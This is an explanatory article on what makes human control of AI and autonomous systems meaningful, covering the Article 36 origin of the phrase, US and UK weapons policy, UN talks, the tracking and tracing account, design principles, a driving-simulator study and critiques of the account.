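# What makes human control of AI systems meaningful: institutions, speed, scale and the right to challenge

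## What "meaningful human control" means and what the control is for

Meaningful human control is human control over a machine or software system that is sufficient for the purpose of that control. Having a person present while the system runs is not enough by itself. The phrase began in a debate about autonomous weapons, and people now apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, welfare payments and AI systems in general. Many laws, military policies and company rules require something like it under various names, but few specify what counts, and the main accounts of the idea differ on this.

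Suppose a computer system in a benefits office reads every claim and recommends granting or refusing it. No letter goes out until a clerk clicks "approve". The clerk clicks all day and never changes a recommendation. On paper, a human has made each decision. What else is needed for human control to be meaningful?

A record of approvals cannot by itself prove that a person controls an AI system's decisions. If every recommendation happened to be right, a careful clerk and a careless one would leave identical records. They would differ only in what they would have done with a wrong recommendation. A clerk has only nominal control if they would not have noticed the mistake with the file on the screen and the time available, if they lacked the authority to refuse, or if their refusal would have been overridden. Nominal control means that a person formally approves or supervises but cannot in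 practice change the outcome.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the group with coining it. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The US military adopted a similar definition in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

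Article 36 was responding to British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be legal as long as the system assessed the legal principles properly. Both statements could be true if "control" meant only that somebody had set the parameters of the mission. Article 36 objected that such a low standard rules nothing out, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no person sets any parameters. It therefore added the word "meaningful". In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that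 control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

The 2013 paper gives three requirements and leaves room for others. First, the operator and the planners of an attack need to know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there immediately and later. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its results. Article 36 also insisted that the control apply to individual attacks. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects.

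The clerk in the benefits office meets the requirement of action on this list, and perhaps no other. Action is the easiest of the three to provide, since a button is enough. Information is much harder, and an official can have some authority without it. In 2020 the United States revoked the visa waiver of the architect Eyal Weizman. By Weizman's account, the official who handled the case told him that an algorithm had flagged a security threat, but did not know why, and asked for fifteen years of his travel history to help find out.

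The group Article 36 argues that people should keep control even if a machine might one day apply the laws of war more accurately. The proportionality rule in those laws forbids an attack in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive, so a commander has to make a moral judgment. Article 36 also holds that the law gets its force from people who could break it and repeatedly choose to comply. On this view, anyone who treats proportionality as a problem for software testing misunderstands what kind of rule it is. A critic can reply that victims care more about the outcome than about the source of the law's authority.

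UNIDIR noticed that as the phrase caught on, diplomats and campaigners began to drop the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether the control was over the weapon system as a whole, its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), or each attack. These are different demands, because a government that tests a weapon thoroughly and knows it to be predictable can claim control of the system while no one considers any particular strike.

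A strict reading may also rule out more than its supporters want. UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns already fire automatically. Article 36 had acknowledged such systems and described the usual defence of them, which is that the operator understands how the sensors work and limits where and for how long they are switched on. This is a kind of control exercised in advance. UNIDIR suggested that states might not need a precise definition, since the laws of war rely on other undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". This seems fair for a treaty principle that states and courts can clarify over decades, but it is less useful to the manager of a benefits office who has to decide this year how many staff to hire and what information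 to show them.

### Judgment, involvement and the state of the UN talks

United States policy refers to human judgment rather than control. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. A commander can exercise judgment early, when choosing a weapon and where to use it, and then let the machine run. Control suggests continuing involvement, and UNIDIR accordingly described judgment as the more passive of the two. The American requirement also concerns design. It makes systems allow for judgment but doesn't require anyone to exercise it before each strike, and the word "appropriate" sets no minimum.

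However, the directive contains many requirements that Article 36's list lacks. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it is fielded. If its algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs new approval. Testing must provide confidence that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels by shooting at incoming materiel in sudden or massed attacks. Most of this control happens before anyone fires. Whether that makes it weaker than Article 36's version, or just means that different people exercise it, depends on its purpose.

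The 2023 wording may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. Later that month, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would offset the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the department's definitions needed only an update, though people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. At about the same time, Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described a committee bill that stressed human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

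Britain has adopted yet another formula. Its government now considers it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the admission that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable but complained that the policy lacked detail.

No treaty settles the choice of words. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule lets any country block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already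 covers the subject, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners, however, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Delegates agreed instead that a group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

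### Presence, involvement, oversight and control

These official formulas use similar words for things that can occur separately. Presence means only that a person is there while the system operates, like someone asleep in the driver's seat of a self-driving car. Involvement means that something the person does is part of the process. The clerk's click is involvement because no letter goes out without it. Oversight adds knowledge, since the person follows what the system does and compares that with what it should do. An auditor may do this very well and still have no power except to write a report. Control requires both power over the outcome and enough understanding to use that power for a reason, so someone who can switch a system off but cannot tell when to do so does not control it.

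Engineers and military planners often describe a person as being in or on the loop. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action before it happens, and on the loop if the system acts unless they stop it. The clerk is in the loop, while a supervisor with a bank of monitors and a stop button is on it. The terms specify only whether an action goes ahead when the person does nothing, not whether the person has the information, time and authority to decide sensibly. Being in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee better control, although many policy debates rank it higher. A supervisor who watches a handful of slow processes may well stop more bad decisions than a clerk with a queue of files. UNIDIR preferred "meaningful human control" to the language of loops partly because the older terms were ambiguous and didn't refer to the quality of the control.

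Philosophers have since proposed to judge that quality by whether a system responds to the relevant people's reasons (tracking) and whether someone understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing). Courts and regulators have developed tests of when a reviewer's part in a decision counts. Both approaches depend on first deciding who the "human" is, which could be the designer, the operator, the head of the agency, a legislature or the person whose claim is at stake. Requiring competence rules out some people but still leaves more than one candidate. For example, someone with no medical training cannot control a program that reads X-rays, however much time and authority a hospital gives them.

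### Five purposes

Whether human control is sufficient depends on its purpose, which people who call for it seldom state. The philosophical literature offers five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability. Distinguishing them is useful mainly because each requires people to be involved at a different point.

One purpose of human control is safety. An algorithm might classify a man as a combatant because of the long object on his shoulder, when an operator looking at the same image can see that it is a rolled-up carpet. If operators catch such errors more often than they introduce new ones, safety is a reason to keep them at the point of decision, but whether they do has to be measured. Safety gives no reason to keep a reviewer there who adds nothing, or who delays a ship's missile defences until it is too late to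 intercept the missile. People may then improve safety more by testing the system or deciding where to deploy it. They may also need little explanation of how the system works, since knowing the common ways it fails can be enough.

Responsibility works differently, because a person can be held responsible for a system without seeing its individual decisions. After an autonomous vehicle kills someone, a court or an inquiry wants a person or a firm to answer for it, and this can be the official who approved the vehicle for use. The law can also make the owner liable regardless of fault, even if the owner does nothing while the vehicle is running. Moral blame is harder to assign, because a person who could not have known that the system would fail has a good excuse. People can therefore be blamed fairly only if they had enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the system. If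 an inquiry only needs to know why a decision came out one way and not another, a software tool that explains outputs might be enough, and nobody would have to be held responsible.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity and is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine is. On most versions of this argument, a person must make the final decision to kill, so an official's approval of the weapon two years earlier is not enough. Doctors and families might object in the same way to a program that decided when to withdraw life support. Better performance does not answer this objection, so people who raise it and people concerned with safety often fail to address each other's arguments.

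A prisoner whose parole depends on a computed risk score wants the score to be accurate, but also wants to understand it well enough to dispute it. Here control belongs at least partly to people outside the institution, either the person affected or citizens who can consent to the system or reject it. An expert reviewer inside the parole board, however good, does not give them that control.

The remaining purpose is institutional stability, meaning public trust in the organisation that uses the system. A company might keep a backup driver in its self-driving cars because pedestrians are more comfortable when they see somebody in the seat, even though the driver makes no measurable difference to safety. The person has to be visible to serve this purpose, but what they can do matters much less.

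One person can sometimes serve several of these purposes at once, and Article 36's requirements seem meant to make the operator do so. Information helps prevent mistakes, the positive act keeps a moral agent in the decision, and accountability gives an inquiry someone to hold responsible. When an attack allows time to think, the operator may serve all three purposes. In other settings, one person tends to serve only some of them, and an organisation that has not said what its human control is for can point to whichever purpose it happens to meet.

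### Whether the appearance of control is a legitimate aim

Institutional stability creates a problem for the definition at the start of this section. If control is meaningful whenever it suffices for its purpose, and the purpose is reassurance, then the clerk who never reads a file has meaningful control as long as claimants trust the clerk. That cannot be right, so reassurance is either not a proper purpose of control or proper only under some condition.

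A human role that only reassures the public can still do some good. Suppose that self-driving cars crash less than human drivers do, that backup drivers make no difference to this, and that the public will not tolerate the cars without them. The backup drivers then save lives by making a safer technology acceptable, and only the company paying their wages is obviously worse off. An institution that collapses because people don't trust it helps no one, and for some systems a visible but limited human role may be the best that anyone can arrange.

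In *Strange Loops* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser distinguished actual human involvement in a decision from apparent involvement. The two can differ in either direction. The clerk's office looks human but is in effect automated, while an online assistant can look automated when hidden staff write its replies. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser argued that such mismatches interfere with individuals' choices about automated systems and with collective decisions about how to govern them.

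In the benefits office, for example, a claimant who believes that an experienced clerk has weighed the evidence may accept a refusal they would have fought had they known it came from the system. Legislators who believe that clerks already check the system have no reason to fund real checking. The false appearance of control therefore removes some of the pressure that might have produced real control.

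A reasonable condition, then, is that the arrangement should still work if everyone knew the truth about it. The backup driver might pass, because many people would feel better with a driver on board even after reading the crash statistics. The clerk would fail, because claimants' trust depends on a false belief about the clerk. Reassurance can be a proper aim where the visible person really does indicate working control, or where the institution is candid about how little that person does. The condition is hard to apply, because a disclosure in small print doesn't change what most people believe.

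### An example: the benefits agency

A hypothetical agency helps to distinguish the purposes. Its system makes 1,000,000 benefit decisions a year, and 20,000 of them are wrong. The agency employs 50 reviewers, who check the system's output and are allowed to change it. Together they have 75,000 working hours a year.

How the agency should spend those hours depends on what it wants them to achieve. If it cares most about safety, reviewers should go wherever they prevent the most harm, which could mean studying the riskiest claims or testing the system before it decides any. If it cares most about responsibility, it needs a senior official who signs for the system's use and knows enough about it to deserve the blame. To protect dignity, it would have a person make the final decision whenever a refusal would leave someone with nothing to live on. To take consent seriously, it would assign staff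 to hear claimants who think the system has got them wrong. To reassure people, it needs only to put a human name at the foot of each letter, which takes almost no time and will tempt an agency short of reviewers.

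## Control as a system's responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that people control a system only if it would have behaved differently had they had good reason to want it to, and only if somebody understands it well enough to answer for what it does. They called the first condition tracking and the second tracing. Printing an official's name on an agency's letters does not by itself satisfy tracking, because it changes none of the agency's decisions. Both conditions come from a theory about when one person is responsible for one action, and many of the account's difficulties come from extending that theory to machines.

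### Guidance control

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism that produced the action, usually the person's own deliberation, responds to reasons and belongs to the person.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would enable a person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead them to act on it. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees from a window a person in the street whom they could help without serious risk. They recognise the reason to go out, but fear keeps them indoors, and would do so in almost any similar situation. They therefore lack guidance control over staying inside. People also lack guidance control when they act because of a brain lesion, a coercive threat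 or a powerful drug they took through no fault of their own.

The person does not need to be able to bring about these other circumstances. Imagining them is only a way to find out what the actual mechanism is like, as it was in the test that separated the careful clerk from the careless one.

A mechanism belongs to a person who has taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see, based on evidence, that their choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. Behaviour that results from brainwashing or subliminal persuasion does not meet these conditions, but someone who knowingly tosses a coin to settle an important matter is still responsible for the result.

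Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven included much that is outside a person's head in the mechanism that has to respond to reasons. They drew on philosophers who argue that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. If a commander acts through a drone, the mechanism includes the drone, its sensors, its screens and the people who work with it. They call this whole arrangement the "system." For a self-driving car, it can even include traffic laws and the institutions that make them.

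Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility could cover decisions that people hand to machines. It requires only that a mechanism respond to reasons in the right way, and software can at least in principle be part of such a mechanism. Some other philosophers think that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape the chain of cause and effect. A machine has no such power, so on that view people might lose responsibility for any decision they hand to one.

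### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The requirement applies however many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the final effects.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that someone knows a thing only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis final. You see Federer win on television and switch off. In fact, rain had stopped play and the channel was showing last year's final, but Federer later won this year's too. Your belief that he won this year is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

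In this sense, a system has to track both the facts and what the relevant people have reason to do about them. Tracking the facts means, for example, that a weapon's sensors would report children near a target if, and only if, there were any. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

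A system can produce good results without tracking anything relevant. In one well-known example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits program that correctly refused people, but only because they shared a postcode, would have the same fault, and nobody would discover it from a year of accurate decisions. Programs that work with probabilities can still count as tracking what is relevant, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be for the purpose.

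The tracing condition, as Santoni de Sio later worded it with the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, requires at least one person who can both understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. It is not met if one person has only the first ability and another has only the second.

Philosophers already used tracing to assign responsibility when someone lacked control at the crucial moment. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything by the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, it would trace back to that person instead. With complex machines, responsibility can trace back to more people. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check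 beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let the pilot do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a later collision. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to any of them who failed in their own duty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for control but do not claim that they are sufficient together. A system under full human control can still serve a bad purpose.

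### A car that shares the driving

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can normally complete a trip by itself, keeping its lane, detecting what is happening on the road and responding to other traffic. The driver need not hold the wheel but has to stay alert and take over when the car displays a message and sounds a loud alarm. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

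Whether a self-driving car tracks human reasons depends on what it would do in situations that may never come up. It should brake if a child steps out, and it should go to a different address if the driver changes plans. In 2016 a driver died when a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. Everyone concerned had a reason to want the car to brake, but the car did not respond to that reason. An alert driver could have corrected the error. Because the driver is part of the system, the system as a whole would then have tracked human reasons even though the software did not. However, such a system is only as reliable as the driver's attention, which may lapse after an hour with nothing to do.

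To check the tracing condition, we have to look for a person who understands what the car can't do and accepts responsibility for its crashes. The driver may have believed the advertising and so not understand the car's limits. An engineer at the company may understand them but regard every crash as the driver's fault. If no one else meets both requirements, the car fails the tracing condition, even if it satisfies the tracking condition by responding correctly to every child and road sign it encounters.

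Tracing can also succeed when tracking fails. Suppose the company's chief engineer knows that the car cannot detect motorcyclists at dusk, approves its sale anyway and accepts responsibility for the consequences. An inquiry would find someone who understood both the car and their own responsibility for it, but the car would still hit motorcyclists.

When people's reasons conflict, an automated car needs an order of priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that runs from proximal reasons, such as a driver's intention to steer right, to distal ones, such as the driver's plan to get home or society's interest in safe roads. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, recounts their example of Lucy, who wants to drive manually. The car lets her, but a few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes back control to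 prevent a collision. It responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one.

Lucy was driving but did not make the final decision, yet the car acted on human reasons, probably including her own wish to arrive alive. A system that responds to human reasons in this way can be under control even when nobody is operating it. The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human, but they don't have to be the operator's and can belong to designers, lawmakers or regulators. A driverless shuttle could count as being under meaningful human control if it responded to their reasons and one of them met the tracing condition.

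Under this account, someone at the switch can also have no control. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on contributes to the result, but the result does not depend on the operator's view of the situation. The operator may also have too little information or misunderstand what the machine can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming such a person would be unfair and that courts might find the charge hard to uphold.

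The benefits agency could dismiss all 50 reviewers and still meet both conditions, as long as its program responds to the right features of each claim and a senior official understands the program and accepts responsibility for it. That may satisfy someone who wants human control for the sake of safety or responsibility, but not someone who wants it for the sake of dignity.

### Turning the conditions into designs

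Engineers need more than the definition to build a system that responds to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore worked out four properties that a development team could aim for. The table applies each to the shared car.

| Property | What it would mean for the car |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and the AI stays within it | The company states where the car may drive itself and what it must never do there, and the car hands over or stops at the boundary |
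| The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations | The driver knows what the car has detected and intends to do, and the car can tell whether the driver is ready to take over |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Nobody blames the driver for a crash that the driver had half a second to prevent |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Investigators can find out who approved the software, and that person knew at the time that they would have to answer for it |

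The term in the first row adapts one from the car industry. An automated car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and traffic that engineers designed it for, and outside that domain a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. People can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to, and a car may likewise be capable of things it should not do.

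The car in their scenario does badly on the second property because it doesn't detect whether the driver is awake. The hiring program in their other scenario seems worse. It scores recorded video interviews by linking candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. It learned these links from interviews with current staff and their annual evaluations. The employer has authority because it sets the pass mark. But nobody receives an explanation of any score, so the employer can't tell whether the program has found creative people or people who resemble the present staff.

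Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare and arrived at nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others ask developers to:

- separate distal influences, such as regulators, from proximal ones, such as drivers;
- treat the technology, its users and the institutions around it as one integrated system;
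- apply the idea of control when evaluating a system as well as when designing it;
- keep updating the system, both from a distance (through new software or rules) and close up (as drivers gain experience);
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear who does what when a person and a machine share control;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure is not catastrophic.

The last of these was not part of the earlier theory. Calvert also answers a rival proposal to certify machines that outperform people and stop insisting that people control them. Calvert sees certification as already a form of distal control, since the certifier is a person with a role in the chain.

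Neither list is based on evidence that systems built this way are safer. Calvert also acknowledges that tracking is harder to fit into the framework than tracing. A company can chart everyone who influences its cars, but the chart wouldn't show whether the cars brake for motorcyclists.

### Comparing drivers' behaviour with their sense of control

Researchers have only begun to measure whether real interactions have these properties. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues based a questionnaire on three of the four properties and compared drivers' answers with how they drove. The researchers left out the fourth, the moral domain, because it was identical in all the automated trials.

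The study's 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset, sat at a steering wheel and overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The researchers fixed the car's speed at 50 km/h, so participants could only steer. Everyone drove one trial manually and eight with automation. In each automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the automation might cause collisions and that they needed to step in when it behaved unsafely.

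Four of each participant's automated trials used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time and the driver feels the automation's force. The other four used traded control, in which the automation gave up steering completely once the driver pushed hard enough and began to take it back about a second after the driver eased off. After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible.

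Drivers responded to the failures faster with shared control than with traded control, where reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations longer (p < 0.001). The researchers detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the gap. With shared control, drivers also used less force and kept a longer minimum time to collision.

Drivers' behaviour was a poor guide to their ratings. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between the two and confirmed one, which was that drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the automation pushed against each other more (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 15 tests, chance would produce at least one result that strong roughly a fifth of the time, so this one may be due to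 chance. If it is real, one explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels like more control. Complacency is a less likely explanation, because shared control had both the faster reactions and, in an exploratory analysis, the higher ratings for control.

The confirmed result is a problem for measuring tracking by asking drivers. The car followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers who felt understood were mistaken. They were apparently responding to a steering wheel that offered little resistance. Ratings for responsibility were fairly high in both modes, and George and colleagues suggest that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel it. A manufacturer might therefore get good scores without improving tracking, by reducing the wheel's resistance and reminding drivers that they are responsible.

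George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for control hold. They present the study as a trial of a method, not as general evidence about drivers, which seems right for 24 similar people in a simulator without working pedals. Their questionnaire also had only a few simple questions about complex ideas and covered only the driver.

### Which reasons should count

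Two inspectors could agree about everything a car does and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant human reasons, because they differ on which reasons those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Deciding whose reasons matter is a moral judgment, which they did not try to make for every kind of machine.

Kozlovski discusses a further objection, by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, that "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the one a person acts on, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who swerves because they mistake a shadow for a dog has a motivating reason to swerve but no normative one. Engineers who applied the account usually had intentions and plans in mind, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argued that tracking must concern normative reasons, or it would lose its connection with guidance control.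 An addict acts on a motive every time they take the drug, but lacks guidance control because they don't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

This has some appeal, since nobody wants a car that helps its owner flatten a neighbour's flower bed. But Kozlovski gives the example of a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, where the addict will lose their child's college fund. The addict has every normative reason to stay at home, but most of us would be uneasy about a car that refused to go.

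A defender's best reply is probably to appeal to the moral operational design domain. The people who write its rules can specify that the car must not drive over lawns except in an emergency and must not judge its passengers' choice of destination. That handles both cases, but the rule writers must still make the difficult decisions, just as a hospital must decide whether its software should respond to doctors, patients or managers. The rule writers will also overlook some reasons, which they may discover only when affected people object.

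If tracking concerns normative reasons, it is hard to use it to assign responsibility. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think that everybody shares the same moral reasons. If they are right, a car that brakes for a child responds equally to the reasons of the driver, the designer and a passer-by, so we cannot use tracking to determine which of them controls it. A defender could rely on tracing instead to identify the responsible person, but would then have to accept that tracking shows only whether a system responds well, and not who controls it.

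### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed on the relevant reasons, those reasons might not favour any one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

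Reasons that lack a common measure are a problem for tracking because there may be no correct balance between them for a system to follow. Suppose a program recommends which of two patients should receive a donated organ. If some considerations favour each patient and no common unit exists for weighing them, the program can rank the patients only by inventing weights. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale does not avoid this problem if it works by giving every reason a number. Kozlovski imagines an officer who asks a computer to calculate the ideal mixture of justice and expedience for dealing with mutinous soldiers. More data or computing power would not help, because there may be no ideal mixture to find.

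Tracing also becomes harder. A doctor who follows the program's recommendation has to justify it to the patient who did not get the organ. Even if the other patient is younger, that doesn't explain why age outweighed the considerations on the other side. The doctor therefore needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in, and those may have no justification except that someone had to choose.

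Kozlovski mentions several possible responses but endorses none as a complete solution. Designers could make a vague standard more precise by picking one of its reasonable interpretations. A person could commit to one option, which, according to the philosopher Ruth Chang, can create a new reason in its favour. Or the program could give no recommendation in such cases, although it would be of little use if they came up often.

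I think... 

An honest doctor might have to begin with those words, because the choice was partly a personal judgment. That suggests a more modest version of tracking, in which a system must never choose an option that the reasons rule out, and must leave the choice among the remaining options to a person who will take responsibility for it. Kozlovski concedes something close to this for blame, where an explanation may be good enough if it shows that no clearly bad reason lay behind a decision. But this version of tracking no longer determines what the system should do in the cases where people most want to know.

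### Whether control requires tracking at all

Wood (2026) objects instead that people demand meaningful human control without specifying what it would look like. If they mean that a person must take part in every attack, their demand is a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons. Wood agrees that people should control their weapons but argues that they can do this entirely in advance.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that autonomous weapons could pass the tracking condition, partly because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood answers that the law expects this reasoning from the people who use a weapon and has never expected it from the weapon itself.

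Wood's counterexample to tracking is an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting, which is a moral reason to turn up the heat. The owner surely controls the thermostat even though it cannot detect that reason. Wood then supposes that the thermostat adjusts to the owner's body temperature, and that the owner can change the setting only in the early morning. If the owner wears a thick sweater and forgets about the colleague, the room gets too cold. Wood says the owner has failed morally but has not lost control.

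A defender can reply that the system includes the owner. An ordinary thermostat with an attentive owner does respond to the colleague's illness, because the owner turns it up. The version with the morning deadline is harder to answer, because nothing in the arrangement can respond to a new reason after the deadline. A strict reader of the tracking condition has to say that the owner has lost control until the next day. Tracing still leads to the owner, much as it leads to the drunk driver's decision to drink. Wood's example therefore succeeds against the requirement that a device itself recognise moral reasons, and shows that people can be responsible for a machine that has stopped responding to them. The loss of control still matters to someone who wants control for the sake of safety, because nobody could warm the room at noon.

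Wood replaces tracking with the question of whether a machine extends its user's will or takes over from it. A weapon extends a soldier's will if the soldier understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and can narrow the possible results before launch. For example, a weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers might be acceptable at night in a place where nobody is farming or building. Wood assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

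By contrast, a program that only gives advice can leave its user without meaningful control. An officer may approve each target that a program recommends because the program has examined far more data than any person could. That officer is in the loop for every strike, but Wood says that officers who simply defer to the program are not meaningfully controlling anything. Not all advisory programs have this effect, and Wood expects that design and training can greatly affect whether officers use their own judgment.

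## Control exercised by institutions rather than single operators

When an officer approves every target that a program recommends, other people have written the program, bought it and decided how many targets a day headquarters expects. Their choices may have left the officer little to do except agree. Several writers on meaningful human control therefore think it is a mistake to look for control only in the operator.

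They argue that control over an outcome lies largely with whoever fixes the options. An operator chooses among options that other people have fixed by designing the system, buying it, setting staff numbers, naming targets and writing rules. They conclude that we have to judge this whole arrangement, not just watch the operator, to find out whether people control a system.

The software company decided that clerks in the benefits office would see the system's recommendation before the evidence. The head of the agency decided how many clerks to hire, which determines how many minutes each file gets. Perhaps a manager also requires clerks to write a justification only when they disagree with the system. A clerk who approves everything may be responding sensibly to these choices, and training clerks would not change them.

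The second premise is easy to overstate. A restaurant writes the menu, but its customers still decide what to eat. How much control operators lose depends on how narrow their options are and what happens if they refuse them all. The people who set the options are also constrained. The head of the agency, for example, has to work within a budget set by the legislature. If control always belonged to whoever set the options, we could follow it upwards indefinitely and never find anyone who had it. The argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that control is spread along a chain of people that includes the operator.

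### What is settled before a pilot attacks

Military targeting is the best-documented example of institutional control. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO forces choose and attack targets, drawing on doctrine, training courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research. NATO's doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which overlap in practice. Political leaders make important decisions before the cycle starts.

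| Stage | Who is mainly involved | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cycle | The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states | Whether to intervene, for what purpose, under what restrictions, and which broad sets of targets are open to attack |
| 1. Objectives | The joint force commander, who runs the campaign | The military tasks that follow from the political aims |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff, legal and other advisers, the commander | Which particular targets go on the prioritised list |
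| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons planners | Which weapons to use, how many, and how much harm to civilians to expect |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The joint force commander | Final approval, and which force will carry out the attack |
| 5. Planning and execution | The commander and planners of that force, then the operator | The detailed plan and precautions, then the attack itself |
| 6. Assessment | Staff who examine the results | Whether the attack worked and was lawful, which feeds back into phase 1 |

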